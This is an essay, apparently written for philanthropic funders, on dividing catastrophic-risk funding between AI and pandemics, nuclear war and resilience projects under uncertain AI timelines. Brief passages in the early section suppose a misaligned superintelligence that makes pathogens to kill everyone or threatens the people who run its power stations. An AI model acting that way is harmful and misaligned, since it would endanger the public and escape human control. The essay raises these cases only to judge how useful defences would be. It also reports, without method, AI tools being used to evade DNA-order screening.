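Many forecasters expect the yearly chance of AI to peak in the next few years and then fall off over a long tail. A constant hazard, which assumes the same chance every year, has no such tail. Suppose a funder gives 70% to a forecast with a median wait of 3 years and 30% to one with a median of 40. The overall median is just under 5 years. For a project with a ten-year lag, a constant hazard with a 5-year median gives 1.8 expected years of benefit, while the mixture gives 14.9, nearly all from the slow forecast. The difference is smaller for projects that wear out. A funder who believes in a long tail should still apply the formula to each forecast separately and average the results.

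The formula also counts every year as equally valuable. If engineered pandemics become more likely as AI improves, the years just before transformative AI are worth more than average, which favors projects that are ready by then.

Some benefits also continue after AI arrives. A mask still works, and people may need it more if the arrival brings several years of disorder. Some people who worry mainly about misaligned AI think that such an AI could make so many different pathogens, so easily, that no defence would matter. Robert Wiblin described this common objection in a January 2026 interview with Richard Moulange, who disagrees with it and works on AI and biological risk at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation.

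The objection is plausible for a superintelligence determined to kill everyone and with its own laboratories. It is much weaker for terrorists who use AI, or for a less capable AI that still needs people to run its power stations. Defences that keep those people alive would also make it harder for such an AI to threaten them. So the formula gives a cautious figure for physical defences, but counting many extra years would be rash.

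### Respirators

A reusable respirator is a rubber or silicone mask that seals against the face and draws air through replaceable filters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the price at $20 to $40, compared with about $1 for a disposable N95 mask. One respirator can last a worker thousands of shifts. In storage, the facepiece often lasts ten years and the filters five, so protecting a worker costs an employer around $3 a year. The United States has about 50 million essential workers. In 2022 its national stockpile held about 540 million N95s, enough for less than eleven days at one mask per worker per day.

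*The Four Pillars*, a plan for defence against engineered pathogens by Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Coefficient Giving, sets a target of 30 million reusable respirators for American workers by the end of 2027, at a cost of less than $500 million. A typical respirator lets through less than 1% of particles. If two people wear respirators that remove 99% of particles from the air they breathe in and out, only about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. That may be enough to stop any disease that spreads from person to person, including a new one. Researchers can't develop a vaccine until they know what it has to protect against.

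The budget assumes a price below $17 per respirator, less than the federation's range. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed a first government purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. At that price, 30 million would cost $1.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie expects a dedicated effort to bring prices down, and some foreign manufacturers claim to make respirators for under $5. The number of workers needed to keep essential services running is also uncertain, and he cites estimates from 12 million to 45 million.

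The plan also requires people to wear the masks properly and have clean places to eat and sleep. It is less convincing for mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might spread through soil and dust and evade the immune system. Workers would then be exposed to bacteria from the environment itself, which can't be masked the way an infected person can.

A funder can buy respirators within months, but persuading a government takes longer. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* describes a campaign of two to three years to win one country's commitment. The argument to officials is partly financial, since one reusable respirator replaces hundreds of disposable masks (Center for Health Security, 2025). Reusable respirators also reduce dependence on the foreign factories that every country turns to in an emergency. Employers could also use the respirators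 for wildfire smoke or a bad flu season, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on a pandemic.

### Far-ultraviolet light and filters

Ultraviolet light kills airborne germs. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength than ordinary germicidal light and, within exposure limits, appears safe for skin and eyes, so lamps can shine directly into occupied rooms. In one test, far-UVC removed airborne bacteria as effectively as replacing all the air 184 times an hour, according to Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, whose author works for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that studies the technology. American health authorities recommend five air changes an hour for workplaces.

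Results from real buildings are much less impressive. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary germicidal lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two matched zones and switched the lamps on in one zone at a time, swapping every few weeks for more than two years. Residents had 248 respiratory infections with the lamps off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the difference could easily have been chance. A later analysis of the trend over time found a statistically significant 12% reduction in weekly infections. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it could not settle whether a small effect was real.

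Far-UVC did better in a Danish study, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), which followed 635 residents of 12 care homes for six months. Infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in a home with lamps in its common rooms than in homes without lamps. They were only 31% lower in a home that also had lamps in the bedrooms, a difference that could have been due to chance. This is surprising because adding lamps should not reduce protection. Each lamp group had only one home, and the study did not assign homes at random. The home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other lamp home cleaned them weekly. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary, and an 88% reduction is too large to rely on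 in planning.

The Australian result seems a better guide to what lamps in shared rooms achieve in ordinary years, although far-UVC may prove stronger. Residents also catch infections in bedrooms, bathrooms and other places that had no lamps. A French trial should give a better answer because it uses dummy devices. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes the trial's 848 ultraviolet units in 12 nursing homes. Some units are dummies with a hidden filter that blocks the light, and the homes swap between working and dummy units. The trial's second winter was due to end in April 2026.

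Ordinary air filters do much the same job as lamps, and the choice between them depends mostly on the room. Kaufman (2026), in *Contra Binder on Far-UVC and Filtration*, compared a $500 far-UVC lamp with the cheapest good filter. In a room of 30 square metres, both cost $53 over five years for each hourly air change they replaced. But filters at full power are so loud that people unplug them, and at half speed the filter's cost doubles to $106. In a room eight times as large, the lamp costs $230 and the filter $848, because the light travels further in a larger space. Damon Binder, whose case for filters Kaufman was answering, agreed about large rooms but thought Kaufman had exaggerated how much filters lose at lower speeds. Filters also remove smoke and pollen, which lamps don't.

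A school or care home can install either within weeks. Covering a whole country would take years of manufacturing, but each room benefits as soon as its equipment is running. A half-finished programme therefore still provides half the benefit, which is useful when nobody knows how much time is left.

### Sequencing sewage

Most disease monitoring tests for pathogens chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it could detect an engineered virus that matches no known virus. Sewage is a convenient sample because it comes from many people at once.

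SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that monitors sewage for pathogens with university partners, had detected measles in American sewage 21 times by March. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. This is encouraging, but SecureBio doesn't yet know how many cases the system missed. Its fastest alert came seven days after the sample was collected. AI now does most of the first review of suspicious sequences, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

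SecureBio's *Building a Three-Day Early Warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, partly to cut the usual delay from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when about one-thirteenth as many people had been infected.

National systems cost more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government spend up to $100 million a year on one, built over two to three years. *The Four Pillars* gives a similar cost and sets the goal of detecting any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, the system would have to detect the pathogen when only about one person in a thousand has been infected.

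The Center for Health Security (2026) wants the United States to restore its wider spending on genetic monitoring to about $360 million a year, which used to support some 1,500 sites covering 45% of the population. Britain is spending far less on its next step. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) reports £3 million for the next phase of a programme that began with polio and now tests for other threats. (UKHSA is the country's health security agency.)

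It is hard to tell which of these budgets is right. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* notes that officials lack evidence on what different designs cost and how well they would perform. Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. In a separate paper on the American plans, the Center for Health Security (2026) warns that the system could become "an expensive data generator" unless governments decide beforehand who will respond to a strange sequence and how. A funder worried about early AI should therefore pay for response plans at the same time as the sequencing machines.

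Most of the cost of sewage monitoring is annual, while a stockpile's whole cost comes at the start. If AI arrives in year three and makes the monitoring system unnecessary, the funder saves the annual costs for the remaining years, which it could not do with a stockpile.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen each order by comparing it with the genes of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Moulange told Wiblin that, according to an analysis by his own organisation, a law requiring this screening would pass a cost-benefit test even if only Britain adopted it. As of January 2026, the United States required screening for federally funded research, and the European Union was considering it in a planned biotechnology law.

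Attackers can evade screening. Researchers used AI design tools to alter the sequence of ricin, a poison, until standard screening no longer recognised it, although computer predictions suggested the altered versions would still work. Attackers can keep looking for gaps even as companies update their software. If a law covers only some countries, customers can also order from countries it doesn't cover.

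Even so, screening DNA orders looks likely to pay off whether AI comes early or late. Many companies already do it, the software is cheap compared with a stockpile, and a law requiring it could take effect in perhaps two years. Screening also addresses a step that stays physical however clever AI becomes, because a person or machine with a design for a virus still needs the DNA.

### Food, crisis lines and refuges

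There is less evidence for the remaining projects. After a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, soot or ash could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Factories can grow protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and companies have already made animal feed this way, but nobody has produced anywhere near enough to feed a country. New factories would take years to build, but food reserves would last only months. Writing plans, testing pilot plants and enlarging grain stores can be done quickly.

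Such plans could also help in a pandemic. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), from ALLFED, the group that works on feeding people after disasters, argues that a very deadly disease could keep so many workers at home that food and water supplies fail. ALLFED expects protective equipment to fall far short of what essential workers would need, and suggests rapidly installing filters and germicidal lamps in vital workplaces and housing key staff on site. The research is cheap, as ALLFED's $800,000 appeal suggests. Building the factories in advance would be a much larger commitment, and hard to justify if AI is likely within five years.

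A direct line between nuclear rivals is cheaper still. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working by the end of August. The hard part is getting the other side to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Nobody can measure how many wars such lines have prevented, but they need no new technology. They would matter most if AI seemed about to give one country a decisive advantage, because Ord expects the temptation to strike first to be strongest then.

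Refuges are places where some people could survive a catastrophe. Finland and Switzerland have enough civil-defence shelters for all their citizens, with protection against biological and chemical attack, but according to *The Four Pillars* these would cover only about 0.2% of the world's population, and only until the food ran out. Snyder-Beattie's cheaper idea is to work out how untrained people could turn ordinary buildings into clean rooms within two weeks, using furnace fans, home insulation as a filter, and a disinfectant made from salt water. After a first investigation, he found the idea less far-fetched than it sounds. He estimates that developing and testing a guide would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and thinks it could be ready by the end of 2027 if the idea works.

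### The projects compared

The table assumes that each project, once running, stays useful for ten years or until AI arrives, whichever comes first. The lags for DNA screening, food and crisis lines are rough judgments.

| Project | Cost | Lag | Expected years of use, median wait 12 years | Expected years of use, median wait 4 years | Main recent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC lamps or filters in one building | About $500 per lamp | 6 months | 7.4 | 4.4 | Shoubridge and colleagues, 2025; Kaufman, 2026 |
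| Nuclear crisis line | Very low | 1 year | 7.2 | 4.0 | None; the lag follows the 1963 line |
| Respirators for 30 million workers | $0.5 to $1.5 billion | 2 years | 6.8 | 3.4 | *The Four Pillars*; Center for Health Security, 2025 |
| Compulsory DNA screening | Mostly paid by companies | 2 years | 6.8 | 3.4 | Wiblin, 2026 |
| Guide to home clean rooms | $5 to $10 million a year | 2 years | 6.8 | 3.4 | *The Four Pillars* |
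| National sewage sequencing | Up to $100 million a year | 3 years | 6.4 | 2.8 | SecureBio, 2026 |
| Plans and pilot plants for food without sunlight | A few million dollars a year | 3 years | 6.4 | 2.8 | *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, 2025 |

A purpose-built refuge that took five years to finish would get 5.7 years of use with the long median and 2.0 with the short one. This test is better for ruling projects out than for ranking those that pass, because the differences between the listed projects are small and it doesn't measure how much good each project does in a year. Lamps come first because they are quick, but respirators would probably save far more lives in the worst pandemics.

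The costs and dates warrant some scepticism because most come from people who want the work to go ahead. SecureBio was raising money when it described its path to faster alerts. Snyder-Beattie's plan has three goals for the end of 2027, and large public projects rarely finish on time. If the respirators took four years instead of two, their expected use would fall from 3.4 years to 2.4 with the short median.

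### Good in both worlds, best in neither

A project that is useful whenever AI arrives can still be a poor choice. Suppose a grant for early AI does 10 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late, and a grant for late AI does the reverse. A robust grant of the same size does 4 units either way. A funder would do more good by splitting the same money evenly between the two specialised grants, which yields 5 units either way.

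At 6 units in either world, the robust grant would beat the even split. The general test is to divide the robust grant's value in each world by the best specialised grant's value there, then add the two results. If the total is below one, some split between the specialised grants does better in both worlds. The total is 0.8 in the original example and 1.2 at 6 units. A robust grant that passes this test may still not be the best use of the next dollar. If the chance of early AI is 70%, the early grant has an expected value of 7, compared with 6 for the robust grant. The robust grant has the highest expected value here only when the chance of early AI is between 40% and 60%.

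People also have reasons to exaggerate how robust their work is. When donors move towards AI, the director of a pandemic charity has an incentive to emphasise the connection between pandemics and AI. The connection is real, because AI may help people make biological weapons, but it would be surprising if a programme designed for influenza in 2015 also turned out to be the best preparation for AI. The same suspicion applies to AI researchers who say their work would help in every possible future.

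One test of a project is to ask what its staff would change if they learned that AI would arrive in three years. If they would change nothing, AI has probably affected the funding application more than the work itself. Sewage monitoring does fairly well on this test because speed matters more if attacks become more likely, and SecureBio has made speed its main goal. Respirators also do well, even though they need no adjustment, because they block particles of any kind, including pathogens that AI might one day design.

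Another check is whether somebody who cared only about AI would pay for the work. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is some evidence that they would, but it is weakened by the fact that a foundation tied to an AI company also gains goodwill by paying for defences against AI's dangers.

Cotton-Barratt advises against looking only for work that suits every scenario. A treaty on AI training runs, or a twenty-year programme to reduce warheads, would not pay off both if AI comes early and if it comes late, but could still be the most valuable thing anyone does in one of those cases.

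### A mixed portfolio

Diminishing returns make robust projects more attractive than the comparison of single grants suggests, because robust projects add a third set of opportunities. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of spending, and AI has a 70% chance of coming early. Spending the whole budget on work for early AI does 10 units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late. Spending it all on work for late AI does the reverse, and spending it all on robust projects does 6 units in either case.

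| Portfolio | Good if AI is early | Good if AI is late | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on work for early AI | 10.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Everything on robust projects | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Best split between specialised work only (84% early, 16% late) | 9.2 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Best split across all three (52% early, 10% late, 38% robust) | 10.9 | 6.8 | 9.7 |

The portfolio with all three kinds of work beats the specialised one in both worlds, although robust projects alone have the lowest expected value in the table. The budgets for early-AI work and late-AI work each shrink by about 38% to fund robust projects, which are useful in both cases. If robust projects produced only 4 units in each world, and so failed the earlier check, they should still get 22% of the budget, because the first few are worth funding even when the average one is not.

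The 38% share depends on the robust projects being separate opportunities. If the respirators and the clean-room guide protect the same workers from the same pandemic, funding one lowers the value of the other, and the share should be smaller.

Many robust projects can also use only a limited amount of money. Once every essential worker has a respirator, extra ones are nearly worthless until the filters expire. Snyder-Beattie thinks respirators, clean rooms and early detection together could provide widespread protection for less than $1 billion by the end of 2027. A foundation with $100 million could spend all the money it sets aside for robust projects on some of these. One with tens of billions would soon run out of quick projects and would have to put most of its money into work designed for a particular AI timeline.

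## How funders divide their money now and when to revise the split

Most private money for reducing existential risk goes to AI, and the amount has grown severalfold in two years. Biosecurity funding has grown about as fast from a much smaller base. Nuclear risk gets less than it did in 2018, and general resilience, such as feeding people after a disaster, gets very little. No single database covers all these grants, so the totals come from funders' own pages and from a few people who have sorted them by hand.

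### Money and staff

| Work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, eleven funders | No total | About $550 million | About $1.8 billion expected |
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving alone | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving alone | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Nuclear risk, all private donors | Perhaps $30 million | No total | No total |

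Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, more than in all of 2025. The totals for eleven funders are sums of the entries in *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), and the 2026 total is uncertain. It includes about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. It also includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

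Foundation grants for nuclear issues fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021, according to database totals quoted in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* puts philanthropic funding for 2024 at perhaps $30 million, almost none of it from effective altruists.

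In January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest philanthropic funder of work on nuclear risk, announced $8.2 million in grants (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). A joint fund it had helped launch awarded $5.44 million the same day, and the two total about $10.7 million once the overlap is removed. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for 12 awards. The promising proposals alone asked for more than $68 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page, so the joint fund could pay for about 8% of what its members thought worth considering.

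The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes technology investor Jaan Tallinn's money, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of its $34 million in 2025 went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and about 0.5% to other catastrophic risks. Earlier rounds apparently gave more to nuclear risk and general resilience, but this is the analyst's impression, not a count.

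The eleven AI funders employ about 110 people to work on AI safety grants, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, which still says staff time is its main constraint. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while tens of people work on each of many other risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one of the largest private organisations working on nuclear and biological risks, spent $23.2 million in 2025. NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists $6.8 million for its two nuclear programmes and $4.8 million for biology.

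It is less clear that AI took this money from the other risks. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) found that Coefficient Giving's AI grants had grown while its grants for other catastrophic risks had stayed about level for five years. A reader doubted this because ALLFED had made deep cuts and two other institutes that study catastrophic risks, one in Cambridge and one in the United States, had also shrunk. Both can be right, because the grants that stayed level were mostly for biosecurity and related science, and the data leave out other funders and perhaps half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The foundation's own figures support Jacco on biosecurity, whose share of the two budgets was 15% in 2024, 16% in 2025 and probably at least 13% in 2026.

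### What governments spend

Governments provide a small part of the funding for AI safety and most of the funding for everything else. The UK AI Security Institute's grant programme for alignment research has raised £27 million from the government and its partners, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. The main American grant for local health emergencies was about $675 million in 2020, more than four times what Coefficient Giving has spent on biosecurity so far this year, though little of that grant would help against an engineered pathogen.

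Global Village Space's *US spends more on nukes than rest of world combined* reports that the nine nuclear powers' spending on their arsenals rose by $16.8 billion, or 19%, in 2025, which implies a total of about $105 billion. That money buys weapons, so it doesn't duplicate what a hedge would fund. Spending on preventing nuclear war and theft is much smaller and harder to count. If it comes to $4 billion a year, the $47 million that private donors used to give was about 1% of the total, so losing all private funding would barely change it.

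The sum matters less if private groups do things that officials can't. In October 2025 NTI held a workshop in Beijing on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country checks its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. The following month, a Chinese government paper on arms control mentioned preventing such launches. NTI counts this as its own progress and is not a neutral judge, but no American official could have run the same meeting. Public money has not filled the gap that private donors left. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming relevance new models for funding nuclear risk reduction* reports that many groups turned to governments after philanthropy declined, and that government funding then shrank too.

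### Evidence and company

The move to AI was partly a response to evidence. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive admits that people with short timelines have predicted AI progress much better than he did. He had spent most of his time at the foundation on global health, and each year he half expected progress to slow. His change of mind is more persuasive than the view of someone who never doubted, because it came after his own predictions failed. Better models had also made safety experiments easier to run, which left money and talent as the main limits on technical research. So the foundation more than tripled its spending on that research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

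Other reasons are social. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a small circle with shared beliefs and close ties to its main donors, which critics have called a "near-monoculture". They add that some dangers may appear only in the future, so the field gets little feedback on whether its strategy works. Organisations also shift their work towards causes that attract funding. An analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants notes that many past recipients had turned mainly to AI in the previous year or two.

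Much of the new money comes from the AI industry, so it would shrink if the industry crashed. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to produce a wave of new donors. AI also attracts foundations that have no particular view on timelines. The MacArthur Foundation has left nuclear security, and its *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* describes its funding in support of a $500 million initiative concerned with jobs, the arts, education, democracy and security.

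Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have also shifted some of their attention from extinction to dangers that people would survive, above all a small group using AI to seize lasting power. Sixteen people who answered an informal poll at a summit on existential security ranked that danger first of nine and biological risk fifth. One argument for the shift is that a pandemic would probably leave survivors, and even if it didn't, another intelligent species would have time to evolve, whereas whoever controls superintelligence might shape the future permanently. AI models also understand human intentions better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes an AI with alien goals seem less likely. And if AI advances over a few years rather than a few days, ambitious people have time to plan a takeover, while governments may still be too slow to stop them.

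These are real arguments, but social pressures point the same way. The struggle over OpenAI's board drew attention to the ambitions of AI executives, but it didn't necessarily show that those ambitions were more dangerous than people should already have assumed. Warnings about tyranny also win more allies than warnings about extinction. A funder could partly separate the arguments from the social pressures by asking which observation would reverse the change. If nobody can name one, pressure from peers is probably part of the reason for it.

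### A declared bet

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, made the clearest public change of priority. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would put its effort into the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it thought could plausibly come by 2030. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but now it expected AGI sooner and believed that the chance to influence AI would close once laws and norms had settled. It said it was "taking a bet" and accepted that other fields would become more neglected, since it would do little or no new research on careers in them.

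When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked it to start a separate organisation for AI and keep the original. The reader argued that newer groups could not quickly replace the reputation it had built over thirteen years, and that if AI was five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to do their best work immediately. A staff member replied that the existing website did not convey how urgent the staff believed AI to be, and that even with a second site they would still have to decide where to spend their time. Work on other risks would still qualify if it helped the arrival of AI go well.

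Both are right about different things. An organisation with a few dozen people can reasonably specialise, and saying so publicly lets others fill the gap. But few other organisations had its audience, and a lack of advice leads to a shortage of recruits several years later, when it is expensive to fix.

### Whether the whole portfolio is a hedge or a bet

Ord suspects that people working on AI risk are betting on early arrival, while a critic of his essay thinks they are badly prepared even for that. Spending figures don't show who is right, because funders sort grants by subject rather than by when the work will produce results. For example, Coefficient Giving recently gave $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant counts as AI spending, but the institute may take years to produce much. The foundation's plan for respirators counts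 as biosecurity and is meant to be complete by the end of 2027.

The figures are enough to test a narrower claim, that the other risks get far too little money. If returns are logarithmic and all else is equal, funders should spend on each risk in proportion to its size.

| | AI compared with engineered pandemics | AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's risk estimates for the century | 3 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
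| The same, with a 70% chance of AI in five years | 16 to 1 | 540 to 1 |
| Private money in 2026 | Under 7 to 1 (Coefficient Giving alone) | About 60 to 1 (using the 2024 nuclear figure) |

The foundation's pandemic spending is too low for someone who ignores AI timelines and more than enough for someone who puts 70% on early AI, which is roughly what a hedge should look like. Nuclear work gets more than its share on either view if only Ord's direct estimate matters, though hardly any of the money comes from people who think about AI timelines. The word "bet" best describes the spending on general resilience.

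Equal tractability is a large assumption. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, written while she was still at the foundation, Ajeya Cotra put existential risk at 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, already accounting for short timelines. She nevertheless advised many generalists to move from AI to biosecurity, because it had far fewer people and plenty of straightforward work, such as stockpiling protective equipment. The midpoints of those ranges give a ratio of about 12 to 1, so with money split 7 to 1, biosecurity would have to be nearly twice as tractable for the next dollar to do as much good there. That seems quite possible. But Cotra was advising people on where to work, and the imbalance in people may be larger than the one in money. A reader objected that the comparison omits AI's effect on how good the future is if everyone survives. That is a fair point for people working on that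 effect, but less so for the majority, who work on takeover or misuse.

Funders could record when they expect each grant to produce results and what it would be worth if AI came ten years later than expected. Adding up these answers would show more clearly how their money is divided between short and long timelines.

### Rules for revising the split

80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, but named none in its announcement. A commenter, untanglerfish, asked it to promise to return to its broader mission if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. Writing the conditions down early is useful because staff hired to work on AI will find it hard to conclude later that there is too much work on AI. The thresholds below are only examples.

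| Indicator | Move money towards early AI if | Move money towards late AI if |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | Outside evaluators find that AI does most of a leading company's research | They find no more acceleration in 2028 than in 2026 |
| Computing power for AI | It more than doubles in a year | It grows by less than a quarter |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | It doubles again | It falls for a full year |
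| Treaties | Talks on limits collapse | The United States and China sign limits with inspections |

Ordinary test scores are poor indicators because models soon reach the maximum. Coefficient Giving's chief executive noted in March that METR was struggling to keep measuring how long a task AI can complete, because models were finishing most of its tasks. No single indicator should decide whether to revise the split. For example, revenue could fall in a price war while research sped up.

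Setting review dates in advance helps a funder avoid changing its split in response to every piece of news. In a letter, the chief executive joked that timelines seem to get longer in summer and shorter in winter. He also warned that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but six months later it was on course to nearly triple. That may have been the right response to a remarkable year, but few organisations could adjust to such large changes in both directions.

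Suppose moving money between fields wastes 10% of it through broken contracts and hurried hiring. A funder with $100 million a year who moves $10 million back and forth every month in response to headlines loses $12 million a year. With the weights used earlier, a split that is wrong by about ten percentage points does as much harm as losing $3 million a year. Correcting it with a single $10 million move costs $1 million, so the move is worth making only if the new target will last more than four months. One or two reviews a year are enough for most changes.

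A funder can't wait for the next scheduled review to respond to signs that AI is about to arrive, so it also needs an emergency rule. Such a rule is biased toward AI, because every scare moves money there immediately but only a scheduled review moves it back. An emergency transfer should therefore expire after a year unless the funder renews it.

A funding floor keeps the experts and records that would be slow to replace. It should be set as a sum of money or a number of people, since a percentage would shrink with the budget in a crash. A reserve lets the funder act before the next year's income arrives. However, Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years, and a reserve still unspent when transformative AI arrives may be worth nothing. The reserve should therefore be small, and it should not be invested in AI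 shares.

### One funder in 2028

A hypothetical funder has $100 million a year to spend and no other donors to consider. It sets aside at least $10 million for other risks and holds a separate reserve of $20 million. At the end of 2026, it estimates a 70% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, including a 30% chance within the first two, and a 30% chance that it will arrive later or never. This example uses the same weights as the earlier ones and assumes logarithmic returns.

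| Situation | Chance of late AI | AI work | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 30% | $81 million | $19 million |
| End of 2028, no transformative AI, other indicators unchanged | 43% | $76 million | $24 million |
| End of 2028, no transformative AI, research automation has stalled | 69% | $66 million | $34 million |
| Clear signs that AI is about to arrive | 5% | $89 million | $11 million |

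Two quiet years remove 30 of the 70 points for early AI. Of the 70 points that remain in total, 30 are for late AI, so its probability rises to 43%, which moves $5 million. The third row is based on the assumption that a stall in research automation is three times as likely if AI is late as if it is early, and such a stall moves $15 million. Developments inside AI companies should therefore affect the budget more than the passage of time does.

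If AI progress stalls, the funder spends the extra $15 million, and probably the reserve, on work that takes a decade, such as training arms control specialists and vaccine researchers. If AI is about to arrive, total funding for other risks falls by less than half, but the funder changes how it spends almost all of it. It keeps the core teams, stops new projects that need more than two years, and spends the rest on respirators and crisis lines. It gives out the reserve immediately, mostly to AI safety groups that can use the money within months. If the signs turn out to be false, the transfer lapses after a year and the funder can rebuild from the core teams.
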